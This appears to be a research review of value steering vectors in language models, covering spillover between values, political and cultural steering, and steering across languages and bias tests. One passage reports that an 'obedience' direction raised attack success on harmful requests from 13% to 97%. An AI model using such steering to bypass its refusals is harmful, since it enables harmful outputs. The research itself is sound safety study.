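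Adding benevolence to G wouldn't help, because three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent, which leaves G without an inverse. The same would be true of 20 vectors arranged exactly on Schwartz's circle. The better a model's vectors fit the theory, the harder it is to steer one value alone. Vectors from real models have thousands of dimensions, so an inverse usually exists, but when the vectors overlap strongly, steering one value requires large multipliers, and the scaled vectors partly cancel out.

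Pan and colleagues tested the correction on their four concerns about climate policy: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward future generations. They computed each direction by comparing the model's activations when it answered as a persona with that concern to its activations when it answered neutrally. Dot products between these directions were about 0.7 to 0.85. The main result is the net steering effect, the target effect minus the average spillover.

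| Directions in Llama 3.2 3B | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona average, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Persona average, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Main component of the differences, uncorrected | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| Main component of the differences, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |

In one example, the developer was steering toward accuracy, and a user asked how to get a landlord to improve the insulation. The uncorrected answer was about cost savings and property value, while the corrected one suggested taking photographs and measuring how well the insulation resists heat.

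Most of the improvement in the second row comes from a fall in spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. Since 50% means no change, the corrected answers stressed the other three concerns *less* than the unsteered model's answers did. If the aim is to leave other values unchanged, 49.4% was closer, at least on average. The correction in the last row fits that aim better because it raised the target effect and left spillover near 50%. Some loss is hard to avoid, however, because answers were limited to 256 tokens, and more text on one concern leaves less room for the others.

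The net steering effect can also be positive when steering fails. With the corrected persona average, steering toward future generations won only 48.8% of comparisons on that concern, so it didn't increase the emphasis. The net effect was still +2.7 because emphasis on the other concerns fell further. Any report of the net effect therefore needs to include the target effect and the spillover.

The results are also evidence against the idea that dot products determine spillover. Uncorrected steering raised emphasis on the target by 5.2 points but produced no average rise on the other concerns, where a rise of roughly 4 points would be expected if emphasis followed the dot products. The classifier directions, whose dot products were below 0.2, had almost the same target effect (55.5%) and the same spillover (49.7%) as the persona directions, which overlapped strongly. The overlap evidently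 matters, since correcting for it made steering more specific, but the shared part of the directions may carry something other than emphasis on all four concerns.

The correction helped less in other models. It raised the net effect of the persona average from 1.0 to 3.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 4.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B. It helped at least as much when there were more concerns or the questions covered another subject. With eight concerns instead of four, it raised the net effect from −3.5 to +9.0, and on questions about medical ethics it added 11.7 points. On the original climate questions, telling the 3B model to emphasise the concern gave a net effect of 16.9, statistically indistinguishable from 14.0. Combining the instruction with corrected steering gave 27.7.

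### Values with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) helps clarify what the shared part might carry. It distinguishes intrinsic values, which a model expresses unprompted, from prompted values, which it expresses because of a system prompt such as "You value stimulation". The team collected answers to 26,334 real user questions, both with and without such prompts. In each set, a language model sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, and the team took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This gave two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten original values.

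The two vectors for a value overlap, and the team split them into a shared part and a part unique to each. When reduced to two dimensions, the shared parts reproduced Schwartz's structure, forming groups that matched his four broad areas fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7). The directions in which the two kinds of vector differ did not show his circular arrangement of values. The structure appeared in chat models, so chat training evidently doesn't erase it.

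The team then steered Qwen2.5-7B with each vector, and again after removing that vector's overlap with the other. The table shows the average increase in the target value on Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale, and in free answers that GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10.

| Vector | Questionnaire | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
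| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap, the prompted vector keeps more than half its effect on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic vector loses nearly all of its effect. In free answers, each vector keeps about half. The prompted vector's advantage may therefore come more from how a model fills in a questionnaire than from how strongly it expresses the value.

The part of the intrinsic vectors that doesn't overlap with the prompted vectors makes answers more varied. With the overlap removed, 40% of two-word sequences were distinct in answers steered with the intrinsic vectors, compared with 20% for the prompted vectors. When steered toward achievement with the prompted vector, the model kept using words such as "excellence" and "goal". For the complete vectors, the difference was small (36% and 34%).

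The part unique to the prompted vectors has a more troubling side effect, which is that it can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. They suspected that this common direction represents obedience to the prompt. To test this, they steered models along the average difference while giving them harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 97% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27% to 89% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along the same direction also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations, but it hardly helped with strict formatting that seemed beyond their ability.

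A vector extracted from a model told to value tradition may therefore also make the model more obedient, even to harmful requests, which is a side effect that Schwartz's circle doesn't cover. The attacks used only the average difference, so they don't show how much a complete value vector weakens refusals. Testing each of the ten prompted vectors on harmful requests would measure this.

Obedience could also explain part of the overlap between the climate directions. Pan and colleagues used persona prompts too, and a single component accounted for 71% of the variance among their directions. If much of that component represents playing an assigned role, it would produce large dot products without making answers stress every concern. Abootorabi and colleagues would not detect such a component, because they subtract the average vector before comparing directions and the average effects before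 comparing side effects.

### Learning a model's own value relations

A developer could infer which values affect which from a model's behaviour instead of starting with a human theory. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for small chat models from the Gemma and Llama families in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They gave each model one of 100 roles or no role, amplified one of 25 sparse autoencoder features, and measured 17 values, including achievement, empathy and social cynicism. Repeating this for every combination gave 2,525 sets of scores per model.

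They then applied a standard algorithm for inferring causes from correlations. It removes the link between two values if they are unrelated after accounting for other values, and it gives some of the remaining links a direction. In the resulting causal graph, a change in one value should affect the values downstream of it. The graph can represent one-way effects, which a table of dot products cannot.

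The team compared each graph with one that GPT-4o wrote from Schwartz's theory and common sense. They tested both graphs on new roles and questions by counting how often other values changed when the target value did.

| Intervention | Downstream values, model's graph | Downstream values, GPT-4o's graph | Other values, model's graph | Other values, GPT-4o's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompt | 69% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
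| Gemma, feature | 57% | 43% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompt | 57% | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| Llama, feature | 74% | 49% | 46% | 55% |

The graphs inferred from the models predicted side effects better than GPT-4o's graph in all four cases. The values that GPT-4o's graph marked as downstream actually changed less often than the rest. But about half the values that the models' own graphs predicted would stay the same also changed, partly because a role rarely affects just one value. In Gemma, a role prompt directly changed an average of 14.6 values, and amplifying a feature changed 4.3.

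The comparison by Kang and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that models' value relations differ from human ones, because no human data went into the reference graph. GPT-4o had to place items such as social cynicism and anxiety disorder, which aren't among Schwartz's values, and invent causal arrows that his theory doesn't contain. The score also counts changes in either direction, so it can't detect inversions. A fairer comparison would infer a second graph from people's answers to the same questions and test both graphs on the models.

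### Whether a human theory is the right yardstick

Schwartz derives the values from people's needs as biological organisms, as members of groups and as partners in social life. Anxiety explains part of their order around the circle. Security and power protect the self against threats, while universalism and self-direction are stronger when people feel safe. A language model has no body to protect, so there is no obvious reason for the same values to conflict in it.

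One reply is that models learn from text written by people who do have these conflicts. Someone who praises ambition probably writes less about humility, and a model that predicts such text well would learn the association. On this view, the circle in the steering vectors reflects how people write about values, so a match with Schwartz's circle isn't evidence that the model has motives. A developer could still use the match to predict spillover, whether or not the model has motives.

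Another difficulty is that unsteered models may give answers too similar to reveal Schwartz's circle. Psychologists find the circle by looking at differences between people, such as whether those who care more about power care less about equality. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) questioned 106 models using Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey, and found that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values. Steering creates variation, but the steering method then affects the result, as the optimised vectors show.

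The cosines are also only approximate predictions. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances between neighbouring values may be unequal, and that opposites on the diagram aren't necessarily the values most strongly in conflict. With even spacing, saving face and protecting nature are exactly opposite each other, so their predicted relation is −1. The predicted relation is only −0.59 for tradition and hedonism, which Schwartz (2022) gives as an example of a nearly universal conflict. The order of the values isn't fully settled either. Universalism and benevolence switched places in about half the samples that answered one of the older questionnaires.

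Some of the mismatch between models and the circle may therefore come from the circle itself. The best correlation, 0.51, corresponds to about 26% of the variation in the ranking of the 190 pairs. Abootorabi and colleagues note that human questionnaires also reproduce the circle only approximately. But they don't calculate the same correlation for people, so we can't tell how close 0.51 is to a human result.

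The model's own vectors could also be used to predict side effects, instead of Schwartz's theory. The two predictions conflict when two vectors are similar but Schwartz places their values far apart. The dot products then suggest that steering toward one value will raise the other, while the theory suggests that it will lower it. Abootorabi and colleagues could check which predicts the side effects better, because they have 190 cosines from the theory, 190 from the model, and all 380 measured side effects. If the model's cosines do, a developer would have little need for a human theory except to decide which side effects count as inversions.

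## One steering direction in different tasks, settings and languages

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, so a developer can add the same one while a model labels political statements, settles a dispute at work or answers in Japanese. In several recent experiments, the same vector shifted answers differently depending on the task, setting or language, which suggests that it doesn't stand for one value everywhere.

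### Encoding and readout

For weak steering, the effect in a given context is roughly

Δ_c ≈ α (v · g_c)

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and g_c is the direction in activation space that most affects the answer in context c. The rest of the prompt and the later layers determine g_c, so the effect of the same v can even change sign between contexts.

A steering vector could have different effects in different contexts because the model encodes the value differently in each one. A vector derived from family dilemmas might then fail to capture how the model represents respect for authority in a courtroom. Alternatively, the model may encode the value the same way everywhere, but its later layers may turn those activations into answers differently. For example, chat training might have taught the model to answer legal questions according to the rules, whatever its activations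 indicate about authority.

Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using the effects of a single vector, but they can extract a vector in each context and swap them between contexts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What differs | Source of vector | Effect on family questions | Effect on legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Family | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Encoding | Legal | 0.00 | +0.30 |
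| Readout | Family | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Readout | Legal | +0.30 | 0.00 |

Each vector works only in its own context if the encodings differ. If only the readout differs, the two vectors have the same effects, and neither changes the legal answers.

Comparing the directions of the two vectors is a poor substitute. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors using seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, yet their vectors often pointed in different directions, so different vectors can control the same behaviour. Steering also often pushed individual answers the wrong way. Some of the variation between contexts may therefore be ordinary variation between questions.

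### Labelling, voting and rewriting

Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein found liberal–conservative directions in the attention heads of language models. Tianyi Zhang applied their method to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested the resulting directions on three tasks. Zhang had each model speak as various US lawmakers and trained a linear probe on each head to predict the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. Zhang then steered the models by adding the directions from the most accurate probes to their heads. A negative strength pushes the model toward liberal positions and a positive strength toward conservative ones.

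In the labelling task, the models labelled each of 240 policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. When Zhang steered 32 heads of Llama 2 strongly to the left, the model labelled most of the statements conservative, and when Zhang steered the same heads to the right, it labelled the overwhelming majority liberal. This makes sense if steering moves the model's own position and the model judges the statements relative to that position. In the next table, a negative correlation between steering strength and labels means a model followed this pattern.

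| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.88 | +0.43 | −0.55 | +0.94 | +0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.67 | +0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse, labelling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang suggests that this model doesn't separate holding a liberal view from recognising one. A simpler possibility is that the vector made the word "liberal" more likely, which Zhang could check with labels that contain no political words. Each correlation uses only seven steering strengths, and a value near 1 means that the labels changed steadily, not necessarily by much. Zhang concludes that the directions carry over well to labelling. That is convincing for Llama 2, but in the other two models even the sign of the correlation depends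 on how many heads Zhang steered.

The voting task used 40 prompts to have the models predict whether a liberal or conservative voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For the liberal voter, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden no matter how Zhang steered them. For the conservative voter, Llama 3.1 shifted toward Trump when steered to the right, as expected, but Llama 2 shifted toward Biden, and Qwen2.5 hardly changed.

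Zhang takes this as a sign that voting depends on a partly separate representation. That is hard to establish from these prompts because each one states the voter's ideology. Even a very conservative model should predict that a liberal would vote for Biden. Asking the model for its own choice would better test whether its ideology affects its vote. Zhang also used weaker steering in this task, with a maximum strength of 20 instead of the 30 used in the other two, because the models often became incoherent at 30.

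In the last task, which Zhang tested only on Llama 2, the model had to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5, used as the judge, rated the rewrites as more left-leaning after steering left and more conservative after steering right. But the effects weren't symmetrical. In the example Zhang prints, the left-steered model added fluent references to "systemic oppression", while the right-steered model's text became incoherent.

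Steering Llama 2 to the right made its rewrites more conservative but also made it more likely to predict a vote for Biden. A vector with the wrong sign would have reversed both results, so the effect must depend on the task. To find out whether Llama 2 encodes voting separately, Zhang would need to extract another vector from voting prompts and test it on the rewrites.

### Four kinds of left and right

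A single left-right direction may also combine several political views that a model represents separately. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided politics into economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions, which match the four axes of the 8 Values quiz. They had GPT-4o write about 10,000 left-leaning and right-leaning statements based on 970 news headlines, then used the statements to extract separate vectors for each dimension in eight open models with about 1 to 8 billion weights.

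The dimensions overlap more in some layers than in others. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality (a left-leaning position) had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for authority (a right-leaning one), but by layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Steering toward equality in layer 8 would also add much of the authority vector, while steering in layer 28 would subtract a little of it. If these overlaps determined spillover, a developer could reverse a side effect by choosing another layer.

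The team didn't test whether steering one dimension moves the others. Their steering experiments used economic vectors and economic questions, so they show only that the vectors can affect the intended dimension. A four-by-four transfer matrix would answer the question, and the team already has the vectors for it. The correlations are a poor substitute, since similarity between vectors explained little of the spillover in Ong and colleagues' matrix.

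One of the economic examples does show a difference in readout. Hu, Yang and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether taxing the rich to help the poor has a positive or negative social impact. They then used the logit lens, which converts activations in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if that layer were the last. With right-leaning steering, the most likely words in the later layers became negative, but in the final two layers "subject" replaced them, which can lead to an answer such as "This is a subjective question". The vector had changed the activations as intended, but the last layers turned them into a refusal to take sides. Left-leaning steering strengthened the model's existing preference for a positive answer. This is only one statement in one model, but the logit lens shows the layers where the prediction changed, which the final answer alone can't show.

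The usable range of strengths can also be narrow. At a strength of 2, right-leaning steering made Mistral enthusiastic about inheritance, but at 2.5 the model produced a meaningless string of phrases about belief and support. Steering did not work at all on some subjects, such as healthcare. The team suspects that their mostly American news data made the vectors encode an American view of healthcare, which would be a problem with the encoding. They could test this by extracting the vectors again from European news.

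### Family, legal and workplace dilemmas

The same value can lead to different choices at home and at work. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, compared family, legal and workplace settings using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes based on the World Values Survey:

- The survival end of the horizontal axis stands for putting economic and physical security first and being wary of other people. The self-expression end stands for trust, tolerance of homosexuality and political activity such as signing petitions.
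- The traditional end of the vertical axis stands for religion, obedience, national pride and respect for authority. The secular-rational end stands for less emphasis on these and more acceptance of abortion.

The team used 600 dilemmas with two options each instead of asking the survey questions directly. In one, the model chooses whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. A model's score is the probability it gives to the option at the self-expression or secular-rational end, compared with the other option. The team extracted vectors from half the dilemmas and tested them on the other half, with 100 dilemmas per setting. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

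As a check on the dilemmas, 65 people in Vietnam answered both the survey questions and some of the dilemmas. Their survey and dilemma answers were significantly correlated for six of the ten survey questions. For trust, one of the six, the correlation was negative (−0.30), so the trust dilemmas may not measure the same thing as the survey question.

When Dang and colleagues steered Qwen along the horizontal axis at a strength of 0.2, it moved 0.15 toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 toward survival in legal ones. The average shift over all three settings was −0.0013, so steering would seem to have no effect if we looked only at the average. But the opposite shifts in workplace and legal dilemmas could be noise. When small changes in a prompt moved Qwen, the team's margins of error for its distance from a country were ±0.2 to ±0.3 even with all 300 test dilemmas, and each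 setting has only a third of them.

Gemma's side effect is much too large for that explanation. Steering the model along the horizontal axis moved its answers to legal dilemmas by 2.3 toward the traditional end of the vertical axis, which is more than the distance of 2.1 between unsteered Gemma and Denmark on the map.

Llama moved by between 0.17 and 0.26 in every setting, so it was at least as responsive as Qwen in this test, and more consistent. All three of its shifts were toward survival, although the team defines the vector so that adding it should increase self-expression. Positive strengths also brought the models closer to countries such as India, which is nearer the survival end than the models were at the start, though country prompts contributed to that. The vector's effective sign may therefore be reversed. If so, Qwen's inversion was in workplace dilemmas, not legal ones.

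To measure spillover between the axes, the team divided the unintended shift by the intended one, ignoring the signs:

E = |shift on the other axis| / |shift on the steered axis|

| Model | All settings | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The side effect was typically at least half as large as the target effect. Combining the vector with a prompt describing a person from the target country reduced the overall ratio of side effect to target effect in all three models, most of all in Llama, where it fell to 0.53. In workplace dilemmas, however, the ratio didn't fall in any model.

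Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are related in people too, with a correlation of 0.47 across countries, so some spillover is unsurprising. But the ratio can't show whether it resembles the human pattern, because the ratio doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall. The ratio also becomes unstable when the intended shift is close to zero, as Qwen's was at a strength of 0.2.

The combined method brought the models closer to real countries by very different amounts. Gemma's distance from India fell from 3.66 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 3.59 to 0.63, while Llama's fell only from 2.45 to 1.86. This is where Llama was clearly harder to move. For each axis, the team also calculated how much of the gap steering closed:

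ρ = (steered position − original position) / (human position − original position)

A value of 1 means steering closed the gap exactly, a value above 1 means it overshot, and a negative value means the model moved away from the country. Overshooting was most common in legal dilemmas, but modest. Qwen reached 1.10 and 1.15 on the two axes for Vietnam and 1.16 on the horizontal axis for Mexico, and Gemma reached 1.06 on the vertical axis for India. The team chose one strength per country to fit all the dilemmas together, so when the overall fit is close, the most responsive setting will overshoot. The target is also a single national average, and people in Vietnam may well apply their values differently in legal matters.

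For Denmark, Gemma moved toward the target on the vertical axis in all three settings but away from it on the horizontal axis, with ρ between −0.40 and −0.17. No single steering strength would have fixed both, because increasing it would have closed more of the vertical gap but widened the horizontal one.

To separate encoding from readout, Dang and colleagues extracted a vector from each of the three settings and tested it in all three, as in the invented example. But they discuss only how each setting responded, not whether the vector extracted from that setting had the largest effect there. If it did, that would point to encoding, while similar effects from all three vectors would point to readout.

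### The same dilemma in several languages

Translation provides a stricter comparison than a change of setting, because the dilemma can stay the same. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, studied 12 Chinese social values on three levels:

- National: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- Societal: freedom, equality, justice and rule of law
- Personal: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness

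These are the twelve that the Chinese government promotes as "core socialist values". The team took topics from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had DeepSeek's V3.2 model write dilemmas in Chinese. Each dilemma has one action that upholds one of the values and another that sacrifices it for something else, such as personal gain. Students checked the dilemmas, and the team translated the 14,400 that remained into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic.

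One dilemma asks a county governor whether to approve tourist resorts that could damage wildlife habitats. The option that represents freedom is to approve them and stress the local government's right to choose its own path. On a scale from 0 (nothing like its own choice) to 4 (very much like it), Mistral 7B rated this option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its explanation in Chinese was that protecting nature was more important, while its explanation in Russian stressed freedom of decision and economic growth.

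The team picked this example to illustrate the effect, and it comes from the model where language mattered most. Part of the difference may come from translating the rating scale. The Japanese prompt uses the same phrase, meaning "somewhat similar", for 2 and 3, although it adds "can't say either way" to the 2. Averages over many dilemmas are better evidence, and they still differ. In the next table, each cell gives the average rating before steering, converted to a scale of 100, with the change after steering toward the value in question in brackets.

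| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language affects the results of steering less than the choice of model does. That seems too strong, since Mistral gained 11 times as much in Chinese as in Russian. Much of this difference is due to the starting ratings, which left Mistral the most room to improve in Chinese and the least in Russian. In Qwen3-8B, steering closed 51% to 64% of the gap between the starting rating and 100 in every language. Llama is an exception, because steering closed 99% of that gap in Russian and only 35% to 42% in the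 other languages.

The results for single values are harder to explain by the starting point. Before steering, when given both actions, Qwen3-8B chose the one that upheld the value about 62% of the time on average in all four languages. The table shows how much steering changed this share, in percentage points.

| Value | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | +15.6 | +8.5 | +29.2 | +21.7 |
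| Integrity | +8.8 | +13.6 | +17.9 | +13.7 |
| Justice | +10.1 | +10.6 | +8.2 | +9.0 |
| Democracy | +0.7 | +5.4 | +7.7 | +5.9 |
| Freedom | −0.2 | +3.8 | +4.6 | +5.6 |
| *Average of all 12* | +5.6 | +7.3 | +9.3 | +7.9 |

Steering toward justice had almost the same effect in every language, while steering toward the rule of law had an effect more than three times as large in Japanese as in English. With 200 test dilemmas per value, a difference that large is unlikely to be noise. Steering toward freedom had no effect in Chinese and a small effect in the other languages.

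Some of this variation may come from the method rather than from the model's values. Xu and colleagues add a vector only when its cosine similarity to the current activation is above 0.1, to avoid steering on unrelated questions. If Japanese dilemmas about the rule of law pass this threshold more often than English ones, the method steers the model more often in Japanese. Reporting how often dilemmas in each language pass the threshold would show how much this matters.

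The team also extracted vectors from the Chinese dilemmas and used them in five other languages, where ratings rose in all five. This is good evidence that the languages share part of their encoding, so readout is a plausible reason for some of the remaining differences. But the shared part may not be specific to each value. Many of the rejected actions involve nepotism, abuse of power or selfishness, so a general preference for decent behaviour would raise the scores for all 12 values. The action that upholds the value is also always option A, so a preference for the first option would have the same effect. The team could test this by shuffling the options and by steering with the vector for one value while measuring the other 11. The second test would also show the spillover between values, which their experiments don't measure.

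The vectors also had some effect outside the dilemmas. On 371 questions from FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark with free-text answers, they made answers less harmful in all four categories tested. On ValuePrism, an English dataset, they improved accuracy on five of seven values, but accuracy on democracy fell slightly.

### Stereotypes before and after fine-tuning

A developer may also extract a vector at one stage of a model's training and expect similar results at another. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

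A summary score can hide this. Suppose that a model completes a sentence with a stereotype 50% of the time, with its opposite 30% of the time and with something unrelated 20% of the time. After steering, the unrelated answers disappear and the opposite rises to 50%. The share of stereotypes among relevant answers falls from 62.5% to 50%, so the model looks perfectly balanced even though it produces stereotypes as often as before.

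Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they vary mostly along a few shared directions. Vectors for unrelated behaviours would then overlap more, so steering one behaviour would disturb others. This would be a change in encoding. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have already removed most of the stereotypes, leaving little for steering to suppress, or it may have changed only the readout. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add the pretrained model's vector to the fine-tuned model and compare its effect with that of the fine-tuned model's own vector, using questions on which both models give stereotypical answers equally often.

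Success on one test of bias may not carry over to another. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes steering vectors for social biases, such as those about age, gender and race. Tuned on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether models guess from stereotypes, the vectors improved BBQ scores by an average of 12.8%. The improvement was 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and only 1% on StereoSet, which compares stereotypical, opposite and unrelated completions. A small gain can also hide harm to groups that the intervention didn't target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found on StereoSet that reducing one kind of bias, such as racial bias, frequently made others worse. It attributes this to entangled representations, but a general loss of accuracy could also worsen those scores, so a developer should also check how often the model picks unrelated completions.
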